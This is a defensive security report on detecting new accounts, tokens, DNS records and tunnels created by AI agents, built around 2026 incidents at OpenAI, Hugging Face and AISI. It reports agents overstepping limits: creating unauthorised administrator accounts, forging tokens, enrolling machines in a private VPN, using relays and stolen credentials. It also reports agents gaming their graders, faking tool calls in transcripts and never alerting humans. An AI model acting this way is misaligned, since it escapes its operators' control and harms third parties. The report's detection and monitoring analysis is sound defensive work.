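# Detecting identity creation by AI agents: new accounts, tokens and tunnels as security signals

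## What accounts, tokens, DNS records and tunnels are

On 26 June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing created two unauthorised administrator accounts, nine minutes apart, on an internal server that supplies software packages to other machines. OpenAI documented the accounts two months later in a technical report on a larger incident, in which agents from the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

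Administrators and the programs acting for them create accounts every day, and most new accounts are harmless. Intruders have long created them too, because an account gives them a way back into a system they have entered. An AI system that works with real tools can now create an account without anyone having asked for it. It can also issue itself an access token, register a name on the internet or give a private machine a public address. How much any of these actions matters depends on what was created and who approved it, and the terms are easy to confuse.

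### Agents, runs and identities

An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A *run* is one agent's work on one task, from start to stop. Operators often start many runs of the same task. For example, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, and agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of those runs. The run is a useful unit because whatever the agent registered elsewhere may remain after the run ends.

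In this report, an *identity* is anything a system will later recognise as a distinct party or address: an account, a token, an enrolled device, a DNS name or a public tunnel address. This is broader than the everyday sense, which covers only people and organisations. An *identity creation event* is the moment an agent's action creates an identity.

Many of these events are legitimate. A task's owner may want the agent to open a test account, and can record that in a *declared list* of the accounts, tokens, names and tunnels approved before the run. This list is compared with *telemetry*, the records that machines, networks and services keep of what happens on them. If a new account appears in the telemetry but not on the list, somebody has to explain it.

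### What each one lets its holder do

An *account* is a named entry in a system's register of users, with permissions attached. Its holder can log in again later, from a different machine, even after the original way in has closed. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker techniques. Its entry *Create Account* (2017) calls the result "secondary credentialed access", meaning a second working login that doesn't require the intruder to leave remote-control software on the system. An administrator account gives its holder more power, usually including the ability to create more accounts and change other users' permissions.

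A *token* is a string that grants access to whoever presents it. It usually has an expiry date and set permissions that limit what the holder can do, such as reading files without changing them. On 9 July, agents in OpenAI's tests obtained anonymous access tokens valid for a year, much longer than a test lasts, though their later attempts to get administrator rights failed.

Revoking a token means cancelling it before it expires, but this does not always end access. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, a user with the right permissions can generate temporary credentials from an existing account. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Account Manipulation*, these may keep working for their full lifetime even if the owner deactivates the original account's keys. A defender who disables the credential an agent started with may therefore not have disabled the ones it made.

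A *service account* belongs to a program instead of a person. MITRE ATT&CK's *Create Account* (2020) describes, in its entry on cloud accounts, how providers arrange this differently. Azure has "service principals" and "managed identities". Google's cloud lets other accounts impersonate a service account. AWS has no separate category, but an administrator can allow a machine or program to assume a role, which is a bundle of permissions. A service account has no individual user who might notice an odd login. Because an agent is a program, it is normal for it to have a service account, so a new one is not suspicious by itself.

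An *enrolled device* is a machine that an organisation's login or device-management system has on record. MITRE ATT&CK's *Account Manipulation* (2022) describes how an intruder who registers a new device can get past a second login check, or past rules that admit only known machines. In the Hugging Face intrusion, late on 12 July, agents used a key they had extracted from the company's systems to enrol an outside sandbox in its VPN, the private corporate network. Within two hours they had downloaded source code through that connection.

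DNS is the internet's directory of names, and a *DNS record* links a readable name to the numerical address of one or more machines. AWS's *Acquire Infrastructure*, which reproduces an older ATT&CK text, notes that some names are free. The holder can point the name to a different machine, and every link or program that uses the name will then reach the new one. A record under a company's own domain also gives its holder some of the company's reputation, because visitors and filters tend to judge an address by the domain at the end of it.

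A *tunnel* is a connection from a private machine to an outside service that gives the machine a public address. Firewalls mostly filter incoming connections, so they often allow a tunnel, which starts from inside the network. People and programs elsewhere can then reach the machine for as long as the tunnel runs. Developers routinely use tunnels, for example to show a colleague a half-finished website.

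A *relay* is a machine or hosted program that passes on an agent's traffic so that the traffic appears to come from elsewhere. On 26 May, in an unrelated OpenAI workload, agents used other people's Hugging Face tokens to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. Five minutes later, they sent a Google search through it. To Google, the request would have seemed to come from Hugging Face.

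### Why a tunnel belongs with the others

One could reasonably leave tunnels out, because a tunnel address specifies only where something is. It carries no permissions and nobody logs in under it, whereas an account or a token identifies who is making a request.

A public address is included here because, like an account, it is something outsiders can recognise and return to, and it makes new actions possible later. It can also be checked against a declared list in the same way. Security practice already groups the two. MITRE ATT&CK lists infrastructure and accounts together in its category for the resources an attacker assembles.

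Tunnels tend to be shorter-lived than accounts, which somewhat weakens the parallel between them. *Quick Tunnels*, Cloudflare's documentation of its free tunnel service, says that the public address stops working when the user stops the program behind it. But that program can be set to keep running after the session that started it, so the address need not be tied to the session. The security company Elastic examined a developer's Mac on which a session of the coding agent Claude Code opened such a tunnel on 23 July 2026. The session also installed start-up entries to keep the tunnel and the application behind it running afterward, including a watchdog set to run every 60 seconds. Elastic could not determine whether this was a developer administering a dashboard with an agent's help or something worse.

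### Issued, created, borrowed, invented

An agent can come to act under an identity in four ways, and incident descriptions often blur them.

*Issued* identities come from the operator. OpenAI gave its agents a credential for the package server so that they could install software, and many workloads shared it. This is normal, but it makes *attribution* harder. Attribution means finding out which agent, run and operator were responsible for an action, and a shared credential doesn't show which workload used it.

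*Created* identities are those the agent makes itself. Examples are the two administrator accounts of 26 June and the sandbox that agents enrolled in Hugging Face's VPN.

*Borrowed* identities already exist and belong to someone else. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that their accounts could write to the platform, and posted the credentials where other agents could get them. When agents used them, they created no new identities, and the activity appeared to Hugging Face to come from known users. A monitor that looks only for new identities would miss this kind of intrusion, however serious it was.

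An invented identity, or *persona*, is a made-up person presented through one or more accounts. The most serious of AISI's cases involved an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agent opened an account on GitHub, where programmers publish and review code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes multiple fake online identities and pressure on a maintainer to approve malicious code.

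A persona normally relies on a created account, but the two raise different security problems. One of the June accounts, "minizfe78", did not claim to be anybody. It was a problem because it existed and had administrator rights. A persona's account may be entirely valid under the site's sign-up procedure but lead other people to believe something false. Checking that the account exists, or that its password is correct, does not reveal this deception.

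These labels fit single events better than whole runs, because one kind of identity often leads to another. The June accounts began with an issued credential. The VPN enrolment began with a borrowed key and ended with a created device. A *forged* token, which an agent makes with a stolen signing key, is hard to label as borrowed or created because the key is someone else's but the token is new. It seems best to count it as created, but the server that accepts it may never have issued it and so may have no record of its creation.

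### Hard cases

When an agent renews an expiring token, the new token does not count as a new identity if it belongs to the same account, carries the same permissions and lasts as long as the task's owner intended. No system will recognise a new party, and counting these renewals would bury defenders in routine events. A renewal does count as a new identity when the new token grants more than the old one. In the June intrusion, a flaw in the package server's renewal function gave an agent that held only the shared credential a valid token with administrator rights. A monitor therefore has to compare the old token's permissions and lifetime with the new one's, because a filter that discards all renewals would have missed this one.

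Creating a repository under someone else's account uses a borrowed identity rather than creating a new one. On 26 May, agents with a borrowed token asked Hugging Face to create a private dataset repository. A repository is a new object with a web address, but it sits under the existing user's name, and the platform treats its contents as that user's. The relay program that agents set up half an hour later is closer to a new identity. It was also under a borrowed account, but it answered requests and sent out its own traffic, so outside sites would see a new source. It makes sense to count the relay as identity creation and not the repository, though a stricter reader could count neither.

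A quick tunnel needs no sign-up. Cloudflare explains that its service assigns a random name under Cloudflare's own domain to any connection that arrives without account details. This is still an identity creation event, because it creates a new public address, and anyone who has that address can reach the machine unless the user has restricted access by email. Since there is no new customer account to look for at the tunnel provider, defenders have to rely on telemetry from the machine and its network.

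Finally, an agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent that gets its own key. If the operator's software issues the key under an arrangement on the declared list, the identity counts as issued. Separate keys are then better than one shared credential because they make attribution easier. If the first agent generates the key on its own initiative, it has created an identity, even if the new key permits nothing that the old one did not. The receiving system now has two credentials to track, and cancelling one may leave the other working. Sometimes the operator has allowed an agent to make keys in general without approving any particular key. A declared list can cover this case by stating how many keys the agent may make, with what permissions and for how long, but without such limits the general permission does not count as approval of any particular key.

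### The matching entries in ATT&CK

Defenders can classify most of these events using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques among the changes in version 20, released on 13 October 2026, but the entries most relevant here are older.

*Create Account* (T1136) covers accounts created inside the victim's own systems and classifies them as a way for attackers to keep access (persistence). The local-account sub-entry of MITRE ATT&CK's *Create Account* (2020) already includes a case in which attackers used Claude Code to create a backdoor account. *Account Manipulation* has separate sub-entries for new keys on an existing cloud account (T1098.001) and newly registered devices (T1098.005).

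MITRE ATT&CK's *Establish Accounts* (T1585; 2020) covers accounts at outside services, including the building of personas, which "may be fictitious or impersonate real people". *Acquire Infrastructure* (T1583; 2020), also from MITRE ATT&CK, covers domain names, servers and web services, and mentions free trial periods as a cheap way to get them.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Protocol Tunneling* (T1572, 2020) fits less well. It defines the technique as "explicitly encapsulating a protocol within another", which means wrapping one kind of network traffic inside another. Its examples include ngrok and Cloudflare's quick-tunnel addresses, which give a private machine a public address. They also include a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker instructed Claude Code to connect to victims' devices through encrypted SSH tunnels. Such a connection may not publish any address, in which case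 it meets ATT&CK's definition of tunnelling but is not an identity creation event.

These ATT&CK entries all describe adversaries with a purpose, and in the Claude Code cases a human attacker gave the orders. Nobody ordered the creation of the 26 June accounts, so the entry fits the act but doesn't establish a motive. ATT&CK is also written from the point of view of the organisation under attack, which is why *Establish Accounts* includes a warning that much of the activity happens out of the defender's sight. An agent's operator is in a different position, because when the agent signs up for an outside service, the traffic leaves from a machine that the operator controls or at least pays for. AISI's security team discovered its own incident by noticing unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

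## Why a new identity in the middle of a run is a warning sign

Security teams treated unexpected accounts as evidence of a break-in long before anyone ran AI agents. In the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid, according to MITRE ATT&CK, the hacking group Sandworm added its own login to a database server. An agent halfway through a task may have no plan to come back, as a human intruder does, so the case for treating its new accounts as a warning needs an argument of its own. It has five premises:

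1. The agent can do most tasks with the access its operator provided.
2. A new identity can outlive the run.
3. It may keep working after the operator cancels the agent's original credentials.
4. It separates later actions from the run that caused them.
5. Creating it takes several deliberate steps, so it rarely happens by accident.

If the agent had enough access and created the identity deliberately, the run has probably gone *out of bounds*, meaning the agent acted outside what the task's owner permitted. An identity that can outlive the run, survive cancellation and separate actions from their source increases the damage that could follow and makes it harder to trace, so it can be dangerous even when its creation was innocent.

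### Did the agent need more access?

Operators usually give an agent the access it needs for routine work. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug gives it the code and a machine to test on, and the fix doesn't require a new account. Operators can make a new account a more reliable warning sign by following MITRE ATT&CK's advice to limit the number of accounts that can create other accounts. If an agent lacks that permission and an account appears anyway, the agent has probably found a way around the restriction.

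The premise fails when the task is impossible. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task it could not complete, because the task depended on files in Google Drive and OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access. The agent looked for a solution at length, then tried and failed to reach the internet through the internal package server.

Something similar happened on a larger scale in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Agents working on the test used the package server as a message board, where they left each other notes and credentials. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there came from those 198.

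Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes runs in which a faulty prompt made the agent wrongly believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. In other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed. A new identity may therefore mean that the agent lacked adequate access or that it had adequate access and ignored it, and the alarm alone doesn't distinguish the two. The task's owner would want to know in either case.

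### What is left when the run stops

There is good evidence, especially for accounts, that identities outlive the runs that created them. On 19 July an agent created an administrator account on OpenAI's package server at 16:48 UTC. Responders began stopping the test runs 49 minutes later but did not delete the account until 00:55 on 20 July. In the first hours of that day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

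In AISI's tests, an agent published instructions for reusing the accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Similarly, VentureBeat reports that in several company breaches investigated in 2024, attackers used long-lived keys from abandoned automation projects. Nobody had realised the keys still worked, because the agent that created them no longer existed.

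Deleting every account that agents created can still leave a defender exposed, because the agents may have left behind keys that can be used to create new credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test run on 19 July in which another internal model found signing-key material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential.

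There is less direct evidence that new identities survive the cancellation of old credentials. After discovering one of the June administrator accounts, OpenAI took the whole package server offline, so nobody learned whether the account would have survived a narrower response. A better example is the one-year tokens that agents obtained on 9 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server and stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential. The tokens were anonymous, so cancelling a workload's own credential would probably not have affected them.

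### Losing the link to the run

Access records usually show which account performed an action, but a name such as "minizfe78" doesn't identify the run that created the account. If a later agent takes over the account, the run using it is no longer the one that created it. The moment of creation may be the last time the records show the run and the new identity together, which is a strong practical reason to record it, even if nobody investigates at the time.

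A new identity doesn't always make attribution harder than a shared credential does, because agents that keep using the same identity leave a trail. Investigators at OpenAI and Hugging Face both found the same outside storage account in their evidence, which helped them establish that they were looking at the same incident. The agents had borrowed that account, but one they created would have left the same kind of trail.

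### How deliberate is it?

Some identity creation is very hard to explain as an accident. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents extracted a key to the company's private network almost 27 hours before they used it to enrol an outside machine. To open an account at an outside service, an agent usually has to choose a name, supply an email address and answer a confirmation message.

Other identities take almost no effort to create. One command can open a quick tunnel, and one request can produce a token. Deployment tools often create service accounts and DNS records automatically while setting up an application, so an agent that runs such a tool may create several identities as a side effect.

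The need for extra access depends on the task, but the other premises vary with the type of identity:

| Premise | Accounts | Tokens | DNS records | Tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlives the run | Yes, until someone disables or deletes the account | Yes, until expiry or cancellation | Yes, until someone deletes the record or the domain lapses | Only while the program behind it runs |
| Survives cancellation of the original credentials | Usually | Depends on the system that issued it | Usually | Usually, since it rarely depends on them |
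| Separates actions from the run | Strongly | Partly, if logs don't identify individual tokens | Weakly, since anyone can look up the record | Partly, since outside requests may seem to start on the local machine |
| Takes deliberate steps | Usually | Often only one | Sometimes none, if a tool does it | Often only one |

A new account is a stronger warning sign than a new token or tunnel, particularly if the account has administrator rights. A short-lived token with narrow permissions is weak evidence of trouble, and so is a tunnel that closes with the session.

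### Objections

Developers and their agents create keys and tunnels every day, and the number is growing. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* cites a 2026 survey by the security training institute SANS, in which 76% of organisations reported growth in their use of non-human identities, such as service accounts and API keys. Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that companies experimenting with agents have probably created more identities than they intended. It draws on a survey commissioned by Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing such identities, but the claim is plausible.

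The most serious objection is that an alarm for every new key would be useless. Security teams already deal with this by adding context. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1136* (2025) combines the Windows record of a new account with information about the user and about which program started which. Splunk's *Detection* rule for new local Windows accounts includes an empty filter where each customer can list the cases it knows to be harmless.

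A declared list serves a similar purpose for agents, but it is specific to one task. Alerts are then triggered by identities that nobody approved, which are much rarer than new identities in general. Some cases will still be unclear even with context, as Elastic found with the developer's Mac.

An agent that creates a new identity is often only trying to finish its task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the intrusion, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". AISI also concludes that its agents acted as they did to complete the challenge.

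An administrator account gives an agent the same access even if its motive is innocent. While trying to pass a test, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. An agent's focus on finishing a task can also make the behaviour more common. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards in training after probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that such probing increased over the course of one training run. Some models also tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated graders.

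A new identity seems to be evidence of an agent's initiative but not of its intent. AISI had its agents' transcripts and still could not say with certainty when the most active agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An alarm about a new account gives a defender much less information than a transcript does. It shows only that the account exists and isn't on the list of approved accounts. Responders should describe it as an unapproved account and leave the agent's motive to the investigation.

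### Pausing without proof

Responders don't need to know the agent's motive before they pause a run. A pause is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the probability that the run is out of bounds, *L* is the loss a pause would prevent in that case, and *D* is the loss the pause itself would cause. If *L* is 100 times *D*, the operator should pause whenever *p* is above 1%.

Pausing the agent suits this kind of uncertainty because the operator can usually reverse it. A pause can still cause harm, since an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable. The pause also has to cover the new identity, because an account still accepts logins while the run that created it is paused. Disabling the account is usually better than deleting it at this stage, since investigators may need its records.

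OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. When one of its monitors pages the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

It would probably have changed what happened on 27 June, the day after the two administrator accounts appeared. A different alert, about agents scanning the internal network, led responders to the ExploitGym run. They found its agents using the package server as a message board and a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They could hardly have shown the scanning alert to be false.

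### How strong the signal is

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a run is out of bounds after an alarm. It needs three rates: the share of runs that go out of bounds, the share of those that create an identity, and the share of ordinary runs that create one. OpenAI and AISI describe the harmful runs but give no count of harmless identity creations, so the numbers below are **invented** and show only how the calculation works.

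Suppose an operator carries out 10,000 runs, of which 20 go out of bounds. Agents create a new identity in 60% of those 20 runs and in 2% of the other 9,980. An alarm that sounds for every new identity will produce 12 true alarms and about 200 false ones:

P(out of bounds, given a new identity) = (0.002 × 0.60) / (0.002 × 0.60 + 0.998 × 0.02) ≈ 0.057

The signal is informative because an alarm raises the probability that a run is bad from 0.2% to almost 6%, but roughly 94 in every 100 alarms still concern runs in which nothing is wrong. People tend to expect far more of the alarms to be real because they notice that the event is 30 times as common in bad runs and forget how rare bad runs are. Statisticians call this the base-rate fallacy.

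In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Axelsson worked through the same problem for conventional security alarms. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on about one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall to about 58%. But if it caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. When intrusions are this rare, a defender gains much more from removing false alarms than from catching a few more intrusions.

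A declared list removes false alarms. Suppose that it excuses 95% of the innocent cases and none of the others. The 12 true alarms remain, but only about 10 false ones do, so about 55% of alarms are real. The table shows this result alongside some less favourable assumptions, all of them invented:

| Assumption, for 10,000 runs with 20 out of bounds | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
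| No declared list | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| No list, but every out-of-bounds run creates an identity | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| List excuses 95% of innocent cases | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| List excuses only 50% of innocent cases | 12 | 100 | 11% |
| List excuses 95% of innocent cases, but also half of the others | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| List excuses 95% of innocent cases, but only 10% of out-of-bounds runs create an identity | 2 | 10 | 17% |

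An operator using the 1% threshold from the earlier example should pause after an alarm even without a list, because 6% is well above 1%. But after 200 needless pauses, the staff would learn to stop responding. Axelsson thought this could happen even when there were few enough alarms to investigate. He drew on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He also noted that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion alarms. If he was right, even a 55% chance that an alarm is real would barely be enough to keep the staff's trust.

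*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course.

The result also depends heavily on how common bad runs are. In AISI's tests, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the invented rates of 60% and 2% applied there, about 73% of alarms would be real without a declared list. But AISI ran a single difficult challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, so its figure is weak evidence of how common bad runs are in ordinary office work.

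Even within that challenge, the rate varied widely by model. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with other models. An operator who uses one average rate for every model and task will trust some alarms too much and others too little.

### What would undo the gain

The list helps only if it is reasonably complete. Owners who forget to declare routine accounts will get most of their false alarms back. An entry as broad as "any tokens the task requires" would also allow harmful tokens. Even a good list does not cover borrowed credentials.

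An agent that can edit the list is more dangerous than any of these. It could approve its own account, and the monitor would then treat the account as harmless. If this happened in half the cases that should have raised an alarm, the operator would catch 6 of the 20 bad runs instead of 12. The operator would also see fewer alarms, which could easily look like an improvement. The agent could do this without intending to deceive anyone. It might add the missing entry only because the undeclared account was blocking its work.

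On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used credentials they had obtained to create public load balancers (entry points that distribute incoming traffic), which may have exposed part of an internal system to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls intended to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. A declared list needs the same protection, so neither the agent nor any account it can reach should have permission to change it.

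Finally, approval to create an identity does not cover everything the agent later does with it. An agent may open the test account that the owner declared and then use it to read files unrelated to the test. Because the account is on the list, its creation would rightly not be flagged, and only a record of its later activity would show the problem.

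## Accounts and tokens created inside an organisation's own systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents created accounts and tokens on the company's own package server and enrolled machines in Hugging Face's private network. OpenAI has published most of the times to the minute, so readers can work out how long each identity existed before anybody acted on it. Neither company has published an analysis of what an alert on new accounts would have changed. The effect of an alert can only be inferred from those times, assuming somebody would have read it.

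| Time (UTC) | Event | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents obtain an administrator token for the package server | None until 5 July |
| 26 June, 20:28 and 20:37 | Agents create two administrator accounts | None until 5 July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a scan of the internal network | Staff investigate and let the run continue |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders restoring the crashed server open a security incident and find an unauthorised account | They take the server offline and rebuild it |
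| 9 July, 16:03 | Agents obtain anonymous tokens valid for a year | None recorded |
| 11–12 July | Agents enrol machines in Hugging Face's private network | Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents forge an administrator token for the rebuilt server | None until 19 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual identity-related calls | Responders begin stopping runs at 17:37 |
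| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates another administrator account | Responders delete it at 00:55 on 20 July |

### The two accounts of 26 June

The package server ran JFrog's Artifactory, which keeps its own list of users. The new accounts were *local*, meaning they existed only on that list, so someone watching OpenAI's central login system would probably not have seen them. The server must have kept some record of them, because OpenAI later dated both accounts to the minute. OpenAI has not said whether anyone received those records at the time.

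The main text of OpenAI's report mentions one new user, but its timeline lists two, "karchive7dee-admin" and "minizfe78". Perhaps the responders on 5 July found one account and later investigators found the other. If so, deleting only the account the responders knew about would have left a second administrator account in place.

One agent obtained the administrator token, and another, running on an unreleased research model, used it to create an account. A reviewer who read only one agent's run would have missed either the break-in or the new account. Only the server's user list showed the new account regardless of which agent had created it.

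A rule that reported every new administrator would have triggered an alert at 20:28, 13 minutes after the agents got the token. They downloaded a plug-in to the server at 23:01, and their first confirmed use of a plug-in to run their own commands was on 29 June. Disabling the accounts and cancelling the token on the first evening could therefore have prevented more than a week of the agents' control over the server.

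The rule would probably have caused few false alarms. OpenAI hasn't published how often its staff add administrators to this server, but a server that distributes software packages needs only a few. An agent taking a cybersecurity test has no reason to become an administrator. Alerts on new ordinary accounts or tokens could cause more false alarms, because programs may create them all day.

### From the network scan to the outage

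The alert of 27 June was for a *port sweep*, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which services respond. This is ambiguous evidence when the program is taking a hacking test, because such a test requires some probing. The two administrator accounts were at most 28 hours old at the time of the alert.

The responders would probably have given different advice if they had known about the accounts, because creating an administrator on a shared company server, unlike running a scan, can't be part of the assigned work. OpenAI has not said whether the responders checked the user list. With an automatic alert, they would not have had to think of checking it.

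An alert about an account might have gone no further than the on-call staff. They had found the agents' message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 and 6 July were not aware of it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Responders found the unauthorised account on 5 July largely by luck, while they were restoring the server. The agents had sent it so much traffic that it became unavailable late on 4 July. The account had existed for almost nine days and might have lasted longer if the agents had sent less traffic.

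OpenAI kept a copy of the server's storage for investigators, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. It also blocked the parts of the token service that the agents had abused and told JFrog about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The repair addressed how the agents had obtained their administrator account, but the tests still contained the impossible tasks that gave agents a reason to look for a way out.

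Finding the accounts nine days earlier would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion by itself, because the agents that broke out in July used a different flaw. It could have helped indirectly, since according to OpenAI the July agents had trained while the message board and an unintended route to the internet were available. An earlier shutdown would have shortened that period, though the first message on the board dates from 12 May, so agents had already had more than six weeks to learn from it.

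### Tokens that belong to nobody

The one-year tokens of 9 July were anonymous, so the server added nobody to its user list, and a rule on new accounts would not have caught them. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents first listed information from the token service anonymously at 22:35 on 8 July, about 17 hours earlier.

A separate rule for tokens could have caught them for either of two reasons. A test that lasts days does not need a credential that lasts a year. OpenAI had also blocked the vulnerable token routes only three days earlier, so any token that reached a test workload by another route meant the fix was incomplete.

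This would have been the earliest warning from a new identity after the rebuild. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems more than 36 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. But a busy responder could have taken the agents' failure to gain administrator rights as a sign that the defences were working. The warning would have helped only if someone had asked why a test run was collecting tokens.

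### What the agents wanted accounts for

The best evidence on motives comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

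This evidence does not explain the June accounts. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, from the agent believed to have gained administrator access first. In it, the agent discovers that others are leaving each other notes, and it seems to discuss instructions from one of them. This makes it plausible that the agents of 26 June were already working for each other, but it doesn't show why any of them wanted a permanent account.

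What happened in July is much clearer. Many agents had impossible tasks, and they had worked out how to calculate the *flag*, the piece of data that a successful attacker would retrieve as proof. They believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, roughly 1,200 of them joined the message board, where many looked for ways to fool the check they expected. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

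METR's team used an AI model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The labels overlap and the team did not check them in detail, so their order is more reliable than the exact counts.

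Agents sought Hugging Face accounts to get into restricted datasets. On 9 July, one agent found a dataset that its owner had restricted to approved applicants, and it asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. The next morning, another agent found credentials belonging to existing users and wrote, "We now have existing HF accounts." Later that day, agents also tried to open their own accounts and requested access to private datasets. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. According to METR, OpenAI said it had observed no successful account creation.

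New accounts were therefore useful to these agents mainly for getting at data, and stolen accounts could work better. One agent chose a particular stolen token for a dataset request because the account behind it looked more established, which made approval more likely. If a defender sees no new accounts, agents may still be active and using something more convenient, such as a stolen token.

Agents also had a reason to leave things behind for other agents. The founder of the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more time, and others wrote in their reasoning that general-purpose access would help their peers. An administrator account that any agent could log in to would fit this pattern, but METR does not make that connection for the June accounts, and the connection could be wrong.

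The account names may indicate which runs created the accounts. On the July board, agents tended to name themselves after their tasks. One that called itself LIBRAW42535 was working on LibRaw, a library for reading camera images. The June names look similar, since miniz and KArchive are both open-source libraries. If the June agents did the same, investigators could have started with the runs that targeted those libraries. This is a guess, and OpenAI has not explained the names.

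On 13 July one of the agents admitted to having accidentally impersonated another, and agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written them. METR counted 19 agents that published keys by the end of the day and 429 signed messages. No server issued the keys or listed their owners as users, so an account monitor would have missed these identities.

Operators can't count on agents to report any of this. Agents often recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Yet METR's search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents did object to certain actions. When one found working email credentials and asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as social engineering,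 and the first obeyed.

Transcripts are also an imperfect record of what an agent created. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined, about 7%, contained faked *tool calls* (the steps in which an agent runs a command). In the most advanced version, the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The investigators found only small tests of this technique, but an agent that mastered it could create an account without the command appearing in its transcript. The server's user list would then be better evidence.

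METR acknowledges weaknesses in its investigation. There was so much text that the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

### Machines on Hugging Face's private network

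Hugging Face's forensic account, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says the agents had taken over an outside sandbox, hosted by a customer of another company, and used it as their base. The sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and used them to reconstruct what had happened. During the attack, its staff therefore lacked much of the detail now in its timeline.

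The agents gained the network path they lacked by enrolling a machine in the company's VPN. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) summarises the sequence. At 20:23 UTC on 11 July, the agents read a stored file containing 136 production keys. At 21:23 they used a stolen VPN key to enrol a compromised machine, and between 01:03 and 04:38 on 12 July they enrolled sandboxes as well. They made 181 enrolments over the whole campaign, each with a random machine name and a new network address. These may not have been 181 separate machines, because one sandbox could have enrolled many times under different names.

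OpenAI's timeline gives nearly the same time for the extraction of the VPN key, 20:18 on 11 July, but puts the sandbox's enrolment at 22:59 on 12 July. The delay of almost 27 hours between the theft of the key and its use depends on that entry. In Hugging Face's chronology, as Intelliway gives it, the agents waited about an hour. OpenAI may have recorded only the enrolment that led to the theft of source code. Two messages that METR reproduces from the board also suggest that the sandbox enrolled earlier. They mention that it has joined the private network and are timestamped 22:31 and 22:35, with no date. Even if agents wrote them on 12 July, that was about half an hour before the enrolment time OpenAI gives.

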